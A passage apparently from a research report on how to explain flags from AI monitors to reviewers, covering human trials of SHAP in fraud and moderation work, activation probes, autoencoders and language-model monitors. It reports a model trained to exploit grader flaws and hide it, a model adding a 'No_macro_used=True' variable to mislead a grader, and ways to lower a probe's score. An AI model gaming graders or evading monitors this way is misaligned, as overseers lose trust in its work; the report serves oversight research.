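For *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) ran two experiments with a total of 159 people. Like reviewers of flags, participants saw only cases that a classifier had marked as positive and had to say which of them really were.

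In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates on an introductory machine learning course checked a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person, the classifier's confidence, and its average confidence for comparison. They judged each of ten people first without a SHAP chart and then with one. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it.

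That difference was not statistically significant, but a trial can also miss a real benefit because it is too small. Weerts and colleagues therefore ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference above a chosen size. The data ruled out a difference above their chosen size of five percentage points, which is much better evidence than the lack of a significant difference alone. However, the students committed to an answer before they saw each chart. People don't like changing their minds, so this design may have hidden part of any effect.

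The charts didn't reduce mental effort either. On a nine-point scale, the students rated their effort at 4.74 without SHAP and 4.81 with it, and a similar test ruled out a difference of more than half a point. This result is less reliable because the students rated one set of five people without SHAP and a different set with it, and the researchers dropped two of the SHAP cases that students had found significantly easier than the rest.

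Afterwards the students wrote about their decisions in groups. They had relied first on the facts about the person and second on the confidence score. They used SHAP mostly to adjust how much they trusted the score. One group noticed that a capital gain had lowered a person's predicted chance of a high income, which made little sense, so they treated the score as too low. Weerts and colleagues worried that the students relied on the confidence score, because raw scores are often badly calibrated.

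In the second experiment, 57 people, mostly graduate students, checked predictions about how pupils at two Portuguese schools would do in mathematics. The predictions now used 13 features, and nobody judged the same pupil twice. SHAP again made no significant difference to accuracy or mental effort. The timing data didn't fit the planned statistical test, so the researchers drew no conclusion about speed. They ran no equivalence test this time, and the accuracy estimate is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for SHAP's effect runs from about half the odds of a right answer to about 2.6 times the odds, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit or a serious harm.

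For one pupil, SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to the number of absences. In their written reasons, 11 of the 29 participants who had the chart mentioned absences, compared with only two of the 20 who didn't. The chart clearly changed what people paid attention to, but neither experiment found a change in how often they were right.

None of these participants was a fraud analyst. Each case had only 5 or 13 features, few enough to read in full, and Weerts and colleagues expected SHAP to save the most effort when a case has too many features to keep in mind.

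### Three fraud analysts and a balanced sample

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested three professional fraud analysts who review payments to an online retailer. The model, which has 111 features, handles clear cases automatically and sends uncertain ones to the analysts.

The analysts judged 200 transactions with no help from the model and 200 with its score. They then judged 300 with each of three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, which is made for models built from decision trees. Every explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the risk of fraud and green if they lowered it. The researchers chose the transactions so that half were fraudulent.

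| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Transaction and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| Score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| Score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |

The score made the analysts faster but, surprisingly, much less accurate. Their accuracy was 51%, about the same as a coin toss. Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but tests by Jesus and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between any of the explanations and the score alone. They still list the recovery among their main findings, and Amarasinghe and colleagues later mistakenly described it as statistically significant. Even if the gain was real, the result does little to recommend explanations,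 because the analysts were most accurate when they saw nothing from the model.

The three methods also produced quite different explanations for the same transactions. SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half of their six features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter. One feature appeared in about 90% of LIME's explanations, and the analysts rated LIME worst at helping them decide faster.

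### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the trial with the same retailer, the same three analysts and conditions closer to their real work. About 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, the true rate among payments that reach an analyst. The analysts could escalate a payment to a senior colleague as well as approve or decline it. Each display was tested on 500 transactions, and no analyst judged the same transaction twice.

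The researchers also added two placebo explanations. One listed six features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the number of cents in the price or the seconds on the timestamp. If explanations help merely by making people stop and think, the placebos should help too.

They judged decisions by money as well as by accuracy. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the revenue lost to wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. It works like this for a $100 order:

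- Approving a legitimate order is worth $400, because the customer should eventually bring in another $300.
- Declining a legitimate order costs $80. There is a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of later business.
- Approving a fraudulent order costs $300, which covers the lost goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud.

These values are partly guesses, but the researchers tried many others and the displays never differed significantly.

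Accuracy alone is a bad guide here. If every order were worth $100 and 15% were fraudulent, someone who approved everything would be right 85% of the time and lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The real analysts, using the model's score, were right only 82% of the time but lost about 9%.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Revenue lost | Fraud caught | Correct decisions | Escalated |
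|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 79 | 9.5% | 49% | 77% | 5.9% |
| Transaction and score | 51 | 8.9% | 49% | 82% | 2.2% |
| Score and SHAP | 67 | 9.7% | 38% | 82% | 3.2% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 66 | 10.0% | 41% | 81% | 2.8% |
| Score and LIME | 58 | 11.6% | 39% | 83% | 2.6% |
| Score and random features | 56 | 9.0% | 39% | 83% | 1.2% |
| Score and irrelevant details | 62 | 9.7% | 30% | 81% | 1.6% |

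The score cut the average decision from 79 seconds to 51 and significantly improved accuracy, mostly because analysts declined fewer good orders. Most of the time saved came from fewer escalations, each of which carried a ten-minute penalty. Without the penalty, the average would fall only from 44 seconds to 38.

Adding a real explanation raised the average time to between 58 and 67 seconds. The slowdown was significant for SHAP and TreeInterpreter but not for LIME. The analysts showed no significant improvement in revenue, accuracy or fraud caught, even though Amarasinghe and colleagues used a lenient 10% threshold for significance.

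Analysts caught 49% of fraud with the score alone and only 38% to 41% with a real explanation. The drop was not statistically significant. Each display had only about 70 fraudulent transactions, so the difference was roughly six to eight more missed cases per display. But analysts caught less fraud with all five kinds of explanation, including the placebos, and they also declined significantly fewer payments when they had explanations. Explanations quite possibly make analysts miss more fraud, but a much larger trial would be needed to confirm or rule this out.

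The placebos did about as well as the real explanations. When the explanations showed random features, analysts lost 9.0% of revenue, slightly less than with any real method. So there is no sign that the content of the explanations helped. Nor is there any sign that explanations help by making people think harder, since analysts took longer with the placebos and didn't do better than with the score alone either.

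Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, looked for useful information in the explanations that the analysts might have overlooked. They trained machine learning models as simulated reviewers and gave them what the analysts had seen. The simulated reviewers lost 9.7% of revenue with the score alone and between 7.1% and 10.3% with explanations, but the differences were within the margin of error. This makes sense because an attribution adds no new facts about the transaction. However, with only 1,000 transactions for training and 500 for checking, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

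Martin and colleagues also found that their simulated reviewers did nearly as well when they saw only the score and six features from TreeInterpreter, without the rest of the transaction. Such a short display might save analysts time, but nobody has tested it on people. Analysts told the researchers that when a payment is legitimate, nearly all the features matter about equally, so hiding most of them could make it harder to clear an innocent customer.

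### Why the two fraud trials disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the disagreement largely to the artificial sample and the use of accuracy as the measure. Analysts who expect little fraud will approve too many payments when half of them are fraudulent, and accuracy weights a missed fraud and a wrongly blocked customer equally.

Both criticisms are fair, but they don't fully explain the different results. If 15% of the payments in the 2021 trial had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught fraud and declined good payments at the same rates, they would have been right about 72% of the time with the score alone and 78% to 80% with explanations, so explanations would still have looked helpful. The choice of measure can't fully account for the difference either, because the 2022 trial found no gain in accuracy.

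The biggest change between the trials was in how the analysts did with the score alone. In 2021 they caught 25% of the fraud and declined 20% of legitimate payments, and in 2022 they caught 49% and declined 12%. With explanations, they declined roughly 8% to 13% of legitimate payments in both trials. So explanations looked good in 2021 mainly because the analysts did so badly without them, on a sample of only 200 transactions. Chance may partly explain the difference between the years. Practice may have helped too, since the analysts had already been through one trial when they began the next, and in 2022 they could escalate the hardest cases.

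In both trials the analysts saw the transactions alone first, then got the score, and saw explanations last, so any benefit from the score is hard to separate from the effect of practice. The order is less likely to explain the slowdown in 2022, because practice should have made the analysts faster by the time they saw explanations.

The later trial is the better guide, but it has limits. It involved three analysts and one retailer. The analysts got no feedback on their mistakes, so they couldn't learn when an explanation deserved attention. One reported ignoring explanations that made no sense, while another double-checked them, perhaps more carefully than in a normal shift. The trial also tested only lists of features, and only on payments the model was unsure about. It doesn't show that a quotation, a written reason or a customer's history would be useless.

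### Confidence rises without better decisions

After each decision, Amarasinghe and colleagues asked the analysts how confident they were. The analysts gave the top rating, "sure", to 12% of decisions when they saw only the transaction and 24% when they also saw the score. Adding an explanation raised this to 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, and the increases with TreeInterpreter and LIME were significant. The analysts also rated the information they had as good 68% of the time with LIME, compared with 54% with the score alone.

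The analysts' results did not improve along with their confidence. They were most confident with LIME, which also had the largest loss of revenue, although the difference in revenue was not significant. A team that asked the analysts which display to use would probably have picked LIME. Their ratings also changed over time, as the same three people had been least impressed by LIME about a year earlier.

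The analysts could tell that the placebo explanations were poor. Their confidence dropped back to about the level for the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they had only the transaction, even though they still had all the earlier information. But they didn't escalate more cases, and their decisions were about as good as with real explanations. Asking reviewers whether an explanation makes sense can therefore catch a nonsensical one, but it can't show whether a sensible one improves their work.

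Escalations stayed at 2% to 3%, so the extra confidence didn't do harm by making reviewers stop checking or escalating. Still, most of the SHAP studies in the previous section measured trust or satisfaction, and these results are a good reason not to treat such ratings as evidence of better decisions.

Much of what the analysts suggested for improving the display was case evidence or better layout. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their team's past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations had been. They also wanted all the important details in one window to avoid scrolling.

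### A live security team

Reviewers may also not look at explanations. In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations*, Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues added SHAP charts to the tools of an 11-person security team that was already using a model to detect malicious files. They recorded clicks and mouse movements in the background to avoid interrupting the team's work. The analysts rarely used the charts, and their decisions became no more accurate.

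Part of the problem was that analysts did most of their work in an incident-tracking system, which showed the model's verdict but not the charts explaining it. To see those, they had to open a separate file-scanning tool and expand a panel. Nyre-Yu and colleagues don't publish accuracy figures, and almost nobody filled in their survey, so the study is much better evidence about whether analysts used the charts than about how the charts affected accuracy.

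### Trials that found a benefit

Some trials with professionals have found that explanations help, and the best evidence comes from tasks involving images. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared AI verdicts shown alone with verdicts shown alongside a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the model most. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lesions in chest X-rays. Both groups did better with heatmaps, and the workers' median error rate was a fifth of the rate with verdicts alone.

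Results for skin cancer are more modest. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations in dermatologists' own terms raised their trust and confidence. In a follow-up with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, accuracy was also 2.8 percentage points higher with explanations than with the same kind of help without them.

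A heatmap makes a flag easier to verify than a list of features does in a fraud case. If the heatmap highlights a possible scratch on a circuit board, the worker can look at that spot to see whether it's there. But when SHAP highlights the age of a customer's account, the analyst can confirm the age and still not know whether the payment is fraudulent.

Evidence of a benefit in security work is weaker. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students on simulated alerts. Participants were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 78% with a statement of what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with confidence plus a written reason. The order of the displays varied between participants, which avoids one fault of the fraud trials. But each person judged only four alerts per display, and Rajhans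 doesn't report how often the AI's recommendations were right. If the recommendations were nearly always right, any display that made people more likely to agree would have raised accuracy. Rajhans works for a security vendor and presents the design advice as preliminary. In another small trial, *ContextBuddy* (2025), accuracy rose from 65.4% to 86.5% when a tool pointed people to the relevant features of an alert.

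Two other recent papers don't establish whether explanations improve reviewers' decisions. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system that finds accounts used to move stolen money and writes a short narrative for each alert. Three analysts used it for a month and liked the narratives. However, the comparison was with an older set of rules, so the effect of the narratives can't be separated from that of the new detector. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) examines explanations of alerts about employees. It states that it studied no analysts, so any effect on their decisions is untested.

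### Marking the words that break a rule

The trial closest to reviewing flagged conversations comes from social media. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judge 2,400 posts that might contain hate speech. Each moderator saw 800 posts with no explanation, 800 with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and 800 with the relevant words marked. In a post calling immigrants parasites, for example, the marks would label "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison. The order of the three formats varied between moderators.

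Showing moderators the text of the rule made no difference to their speed. They were experienced and knew the rules, and most said they looked at the text only when in doubt. Marking the words saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds, with no significant change in accuracy. Nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster and three became slower. Those three had all seen the marked posts first. In total, 84% of the moderators said afterwards that they preferred the marks.

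A 7.4% saving is small for one reviewer, but in the earlier example of 10,090 flags a day at five minutes each, it would save about 62 hours a day. This is only a rough estimate, because a long agent session is very different from a short post. The marks could save more time in an agent session if they directed the reviewer to the right command, or none if the reviewer had to read the whole session anyway.

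The marks in this trial were also unusually good. People wrote them and the researchers corrected them further, because the best available model's marks were too poor for a fair test. The researchers deliberately included 10% of posts that broke the rules but came with wrong explanations, and another 10% that broke no rule. The moderators were not significantly less accurate on either kind. That is encouraging, although Calabrese and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which wrong explanations changed the minds of less experienced online workers. Because 90% of the posts broke a rule, the trial also provides little evidence about a queue in which nearly every flag is false.

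People also seem more likely to use an explanation they can check quickly. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an AI assistant for a university's security team that investigates an alert and drafts a report. At first it presented its search results as text. These were correct, but analysts didn't want to rely on them, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. They used the assistant for three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the language model could not have made up, and analysts used the assistant for 105 tickets in the next nine weeks.

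This was not a controlled trial. The analysts chose which tickets to give the assistant, more of them may have got used to it over time, and nobody independently checked whether their decisions were right. But they reused at least part of the draft in 91% of reports and agreed with its verdict in only 67%, so they did not simply accept whatever came with a screenshot. Of the 40 alerts that the assistant called uncertain, they closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those 26 concerned a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, which looks suspicious, but students at this university often set it up for themselves.

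## Explaining a flag raised by an activation probe

For each token, an activation probe takes in a list of numbers that the monitored model has computed (3,584 of them in the small model Qwen2.5-7B). These numbers have no names and individually rarely mean anything a reviewer could look up, whereas an attribution for a fraud model at least refers to a named column, such as the age of the customer's account.

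The software around the probe may pass on even less information. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a library for running probes on live models. In the simplest setup, a probe returns one number, which the library compares with a threshold. When the library posts results to another system, it removes the user's prompt by default. This protects privacy, but whoever receives the flag has only a number and nothing to check it against.

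### How a probe computes its score

A linear probe has one learned weight for each number in the activation. To score a token, it multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products:

token score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If an activation had only three numbers (2, −1 and 3) and the weights were 1, 1.5 and 1.5, the score would be 2 − 1.5 + 4.5 = 5. A positive score counts towards "harmful" and a negative one against it.

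The probe then combines the token scores into one score for the whole text. It can take their mean or their maximum. An attention probe instead takes a weighted average, using a second set of learned weights to give each token an attention score. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each attention score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results to get that token's share of the average. The shares add up to 1.

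Suppose four tokens score −2, −1, 0 and 5, and the monitor raises a flag when the combined score is above 1:

| Combining rule | Combined score | Flag? | Token that seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | No | None in particular |
| Maximum | 5 | Yes | The fourth |
| Attention scores of 0, 0, 0 and 2 | 3.3 | Yes | The fourth |
| Attention scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0 | −1.0 | No | The first |

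The token scores are the same in every row, but the verdict and the token a reviewer would blame both change. Text length also matters, because adding another 96 tokens that score −1 each would lower the mean to −0.94 but leave the maximum at 5.

The maximum gives the simplest explanation, because the verdict depends on a single token. But when McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules on short texts, attention was the most accurate overall, closely followed by the mean and a similar weighted average. They think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it. The maximum did fairly well on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough. So a flag from one of the more accurate probes may not be explained by any single token.

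### Long inputs and harmless security questions

The ranking reverses on very long inputs. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* used short prompts to train probes to detect requests for help with hacking. It then tested them on prompts that placed a harmful request before, after or between whole code repositories, and on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

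| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 88% | 0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax with 20 sets of weights | 0% | 82% |
| Best window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The mean and attention probes missed most attacks because the many tokens of harmless code outweighed the few harmful ones. MultiMax adds up the highest token score from each of several sets of weights, so harmless code can't lower the total, but each token in a million-token prompt is another chance for a false alarm. For further work, the researchers chose a probe that takes an attention-weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts did about as well, but its training cost 22 times as much.

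The windowed probe can also help reviewers by pointing to a short passage in a prompt too long to read in full, though it wasn't designed for this.

The flagged passage won't always help the reviewer much. When the researchers set thresholds, they counted false flags on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false flags on harmless questions about security. At the resulting threshold, the chosen probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, 6.7% of short security questions and 11.5% of longer security conversations. The security examples were deliberately hard, such as a request to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Accepting more false flags on security questions makes sense for a company with mostly ordinary traffic. But many of the flagged conversations will belong to students and defenders, and a justification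 that points to words about hacking will fit them as well as it fits an attacker.

### Highlighted tokens

The easiest justification to produce is a transcript coloured by token score. McKenzie and colleagues coloured two prompts in two ways, once by how strongly each token suggested high stakes and once by how much attention the probe gave it. In the first prompt, "money" and "launder" were high on both, and the probe classed the prompt as high-stakes. In the second, "jammer" suggested high stakes, but the probe gave most of its attention to "research" and "purposes" and classed the prompt as low-stakes. The first colouring alone would highlight "jammer" without showing why the probe classed the prompt as low-stakes. Seeing both colourings would help a developer, who might conclude that a user can lower the probe's score by mentioning research. McKenzie and colleagues did not test whether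 the colourings help reviewers.

For the agent that opened credentials.env, a highlight might land on the command that opened the file, which would save the reviewer from searching a session of several hundred steps. It could also land on an uninformative token. The model computes each token's activation partly from the text before it, so whatever caused the signal may be much earlier than the token where the probe read it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a line of code that rewarded even numbers. They found that the model strongly encoded this rule at the closing angle bracket of the tag around the code. A probe for reward-seeking might well highlight that bracket.

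Tracing a probe's signal back to the tokens that produced it may not turn up words a reviewer would expect. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) tried this with probes that predict which relation a text is about. The tokens that contributed most were only weakly related to the words typical of that relation, with average correlations of about 0.1. The attributions may still have been correct, but a reader could not have confirmed them by looking at the tokens. The probe's weights are no easier to interpret. When *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) matched one set of probes' weights to the nearest vocabulary words, the results included "softer", "tramp" and "blaze".

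A better check is to delete the highlighted words and run the probe again. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classed a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but classed it as low-stakes without the word "emergency". A reviewer who saw this could dismiss the flag in seconds. For the credentials file, the same test would show only that the flag depended on the file's name, not whether the flag was right.

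Researchers can also trace a probe's score through the model's internal computation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that removing the features behind a probe's score lowered the score but mostly left the model's next word unchanged. Removing the features behind the next word changed that word in at least 92% of cases and hardly affected the probe's score. So even a perfect account of why a probe fired may not explain why the model acted as it did, which is often what a reviewer of an agent wants to know.

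### Similar past flags

A company could save the activation behind every flag and look up the closest matches when a new flag arrives. For the credentials file, the reviewer might learn that the 20 most similar flags all involved agents opening such files, and that reviewers upheld two of them. The past cases may also show the reviewer what to check first, which a count of upheld flags would not.

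The method would probably be poor at separating dangerous sessions from harmless ones that differ only in a detail. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a simple linear reader to match single activations to short descriptions of conversations. It ranked the right description above one of a different conversation 86% of the time. When Denamganaï instead used wrong descriptions that differed in only one or two details, and reworded the right one, the activation gave the reader no measurable help. Whether a password is live or a dummy is that kind of detail, so the 20 closest matches to a dangerous session could easily all be harmless. A new kind of attack has no good matches, but the software will still return the nearest 20.

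### Labelled features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large fixed collection. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the texts in which the feature is strongest and names what they have in common.

Features suit linear probes because the probe's score can be divided among them. Each feature contributes its strength multiplied by the probe's score for one unit of that feature. Suppose a token in the credentials session scores 5. A feature labelled "passwords and keys" has a strength of 3 and a score of 1.5 per unit, so it adds 4.5. "Failing tests" has a strength of 2 and a score of −0.5 per unit, so it subtracts 1. The remaining 1.5 comes from parts of the activation that the features don't cover.

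As with SHAP, the reviewer learns only that the flag is about passwords. The label may also be wrong, and the part that isn't covered may be the important one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the gaps in coverage as unpredictable. McKenzie and colleagues cited doubts about reliability when they chose ordinary probes over sparse autoencoders.

In an audit at Anthropic, an AI investigator had to work out what was behind a model's odd habits. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Sparse-autoencoder features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the shared motive behind them, and they did not reliably improve the investigator's success rate.

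### A second reading of the transcript

The company can also give the flagged transcript to a language model. For the credentials file, the model's answer might be that the agent opened the file after the test failed to reach the database, that the file holds a password marked "tests only", and that the project's instructions for developers include loading the file. The model can quote the line that supports each statement, which gives reviewers case evidence that nothing computed from the probe provides.

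A second model that reads the flagged text can't explain why the probe fired. It has no access to the probe's calculation, so any reason it gives is a guess. It could also dismiss a correct flag because the activation contained information that the text doesn't show.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, measured how much worse monitors perform when they read activations from a rerun instead of the original run. They trained monitors to judge whether a user's hint, or an instruction hidden in a tool's output, had changed a model's answer. For the reruns, they changed the wording, the chat format or the system prompt. Monitors that read the original activations always performed better, but their AUROC was at most 0.014 higher than with the best rerun.

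That is reassuring about reruns but less so about outside readers, because in every case the text went back through the same model and the monitors still read activations. Without special training, the models scored only 0.64 to 0.80 at the task, while trained monitors scored 0.96 to 0.98 on the original run. A general-purpose language model that has only the text could miss a lot.

In the study, feeding the exact transcript back through the same model gave nearly the same results as using its live activations. A company can therefore save the text and run demanding explanation tools later, on the few sessions that a probe flags.

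### Turning activations into text

The most ambitious of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026. It consists of two retrained copies of the monitored model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer writes a description, typically about 500 tokens long, of a single activation. The reconstructor predicts the activation from that description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared distance between the original and predicted activations. A description that allows a good reconstruction should contain much of the information in the activation.

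Researchers score the pair by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error / average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where guessing the mean scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. They first trained each autoencoder on summaries written by Claude so that its descriptions would be in readable English, but the later training doesn't directly reward a description for being true.

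The descriptions are still informative. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model switched to a rhyme such as "mouse" or "house". This is much better evidence than a plausible description alone, because editing the description predictably changed the model's output.

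In a case closer to monitoring, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions portrayed this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model had written nothing about misleading anyone. A reviewer can seldom get this kind of information about intent from a transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in the chocolate audit, investigators who had these descriptions but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the descriptions, they found it less than 3% of the time.

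### False statements and cost

The descriptions also contain many fabrications. For the rhyming couplet, one description included the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. They advise readers to look for themes and confirm them by other means. Suppose a description of the credentials session included the claims that the user had forbidden the agent to read secrets and that the agent wanted the password in order to pass the test. A reviewer could check the first claim against the transcript in a minute, but would have no way to check the second, which would matter more to the decision.

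A good reconstruction score doesn't make such claims trustworthy. Denamganaï shows why with a thought experiment. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "allowed" wherever it now writes "forbidden", and the reconstructor swapped the words back before rebuilding the activation. The score would be the same, but readers would get the opposite message. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related argument that a word raises the score if it moves the reconstruction in the right direction, whether or not the word is true.

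*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found reconstructions that depended on wording whose content was false. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which an autoencoder first trained on implausible descriptions reached a final score of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard one. A language model judged only 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, compared with 7.6% of the standard one's.

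It is unclear whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a roughly constant rate of false claims during training, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found on three open models that false claims increased as reconstruction improved. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims with a version that draws on several layers and positions. This version also handles long transcripts better. They also found that long training could make the descriptions less useful for some kinds of audit.

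The method is practical only for small parts of a session, because describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean writing about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical for much longer transcripts. Describing only a sample of tokens can miss things. In a test where Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote in its response that the situation might be a test. Descriptions of 50 randomly chosen tokens revealed this suspicion less often than reading the response did. A probe's highlight could help choose which tokens to describe, although it may mark the wrong ones.

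### Testing the descriptions as a monitoring tool

In October 2026, Denamganaï tested whether a reader of these descriptions can tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. He used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, with autoencoders released by other researchers, and just under 100 real chatbot conversations for each model. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then produced up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims. A second language model, standing in for a human reviewer, read either the autoencoder's description or the transcript and had to pick the true account.

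Some false accounts could be recognized without the right description, so Denamganaï also ran the judge with a description of a different conversation. On the Qwen conversations, the judge scored 0.563 with the wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, where 0.5 is chance. The right description therefore closed 12% of the gap between 0.563 and a perfect score. For Gemma, it closed about 25% of the equivalent gap. The transcript closed between 92% and 100%. This result is partly by construction, because Denamganaï had discarded any false account that a model with the transcript could not reject. But even a much simpler program, which only estimates whether one text implies another, closed 63% of the gap when given the transcript.

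The descriptions did much better when the wrong accounts came from other conversations. The descriptions capture the gist of a conversation but lose most of the details, which a reviewer needs when deciding about a credentials file.

This first test favours the transcript, which contains every answer. A second test covered whether a hint caused a model's answer, which a transcript cannot settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had caused the switch. In a matching set of prompts, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, but a linear probe on the activations separated them fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.87.

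The more than 1,000 descriptions covered the question and its topic, but none mentioned a hint. No monitor that read them closed more than 8% of the gap to a perfect score. If a company attached such a description to the probe's flag, the flag could be correct while the description was about something else, and a reviewer would probably trust the description.

The test used no human reviewers and took only one description from one position for each answer, so the hint might have shown up elsewhere. Anthropic's autoencoders for its larger models may also be better, as the macro case suggests. Still, the test is the most direct evidence available on this use, and it gives little reason to show reviewers the descriptions.

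### Whether a probe's flag should go straight to a person

In most cases, a language model should read the transcript first and attach evidence about the case. Highlights, past flags and features can't supply that evidence, and having people collect it by hand makes little sense when most flags are false. The model should be instructed to describe what happened in the session, with quotations, and not to explain why the probe fired. The reviewer can get the probe's score and highest-scoring passage separately, with a note that the cause may be earlier in the text.

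A queue as small as OpenAI's can do without the extra stage.

It is harder to decide whether the second model may discard flags on its own, because it will not always be more accurate than the probe. In the Gemini tests, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of the short security questions, twice the rate of the chosen probe. More importantly, the hint experiment shows that a probe can detect something that isn't visible in the text. In these cases the probe adds most to a text monitor, but a second model that reads the text is also most likely to discard its flags.

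Checking a random sample of the discarded flags would not catch this. In the earlier example, the second monitor discarded about 9,500 flags a day, of which four or five were correct. A person who checked 50 at random each day would find a correct one about every six weeks. Checking the discarded flags with the highest probe scores would be better. Reviewing 100 a day at five minutes each takes a little over eight hours, and reviewers should start with the full transcript instead of the second monitor's reasons for dismissing the flag. For the few flags that depend on what an agent intended, a specialist could run an autoencoder on the tokens around the flag and treat anything it produces as a lead to check.

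## Written reasons and quoted evidence from language-model monitors

A language-model monitor can quote the transcript and give a reason for its flags, which makes them easier to check than a probe's but more persuasive when they are wrong.

### What the monitor can return

A complete report gives a verdict, a category of misbehaviour, a severity, quoted passages, a reason, and the rule that the behaviour broke. Developers choose which of these to request. OpenAI's coding-agent monitor, for example, assigns a category and a severity. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a guard model that lists the words or phrases that make a prompt unsafe and can write out its reasoning later if asked. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, suggests that models also highlight the relevant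 policy clauses, so that moderators don't have to match each post to a complex set of rules.

Reviewers may ignore a rule they already know. Only 8% of the Snapchat moderators told Calabrese and colleagues that they consistently used the rule's text, while 60% said they consistently used the marked words. Showing the rule is probably more useful when the reviewer could not have known it, for example when it is an instruction in one project's files.

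Here are a bad and a good report on the agent that opened credentials.env:

| Part | Bad report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Misbehaviour | Possible breach of a rule |
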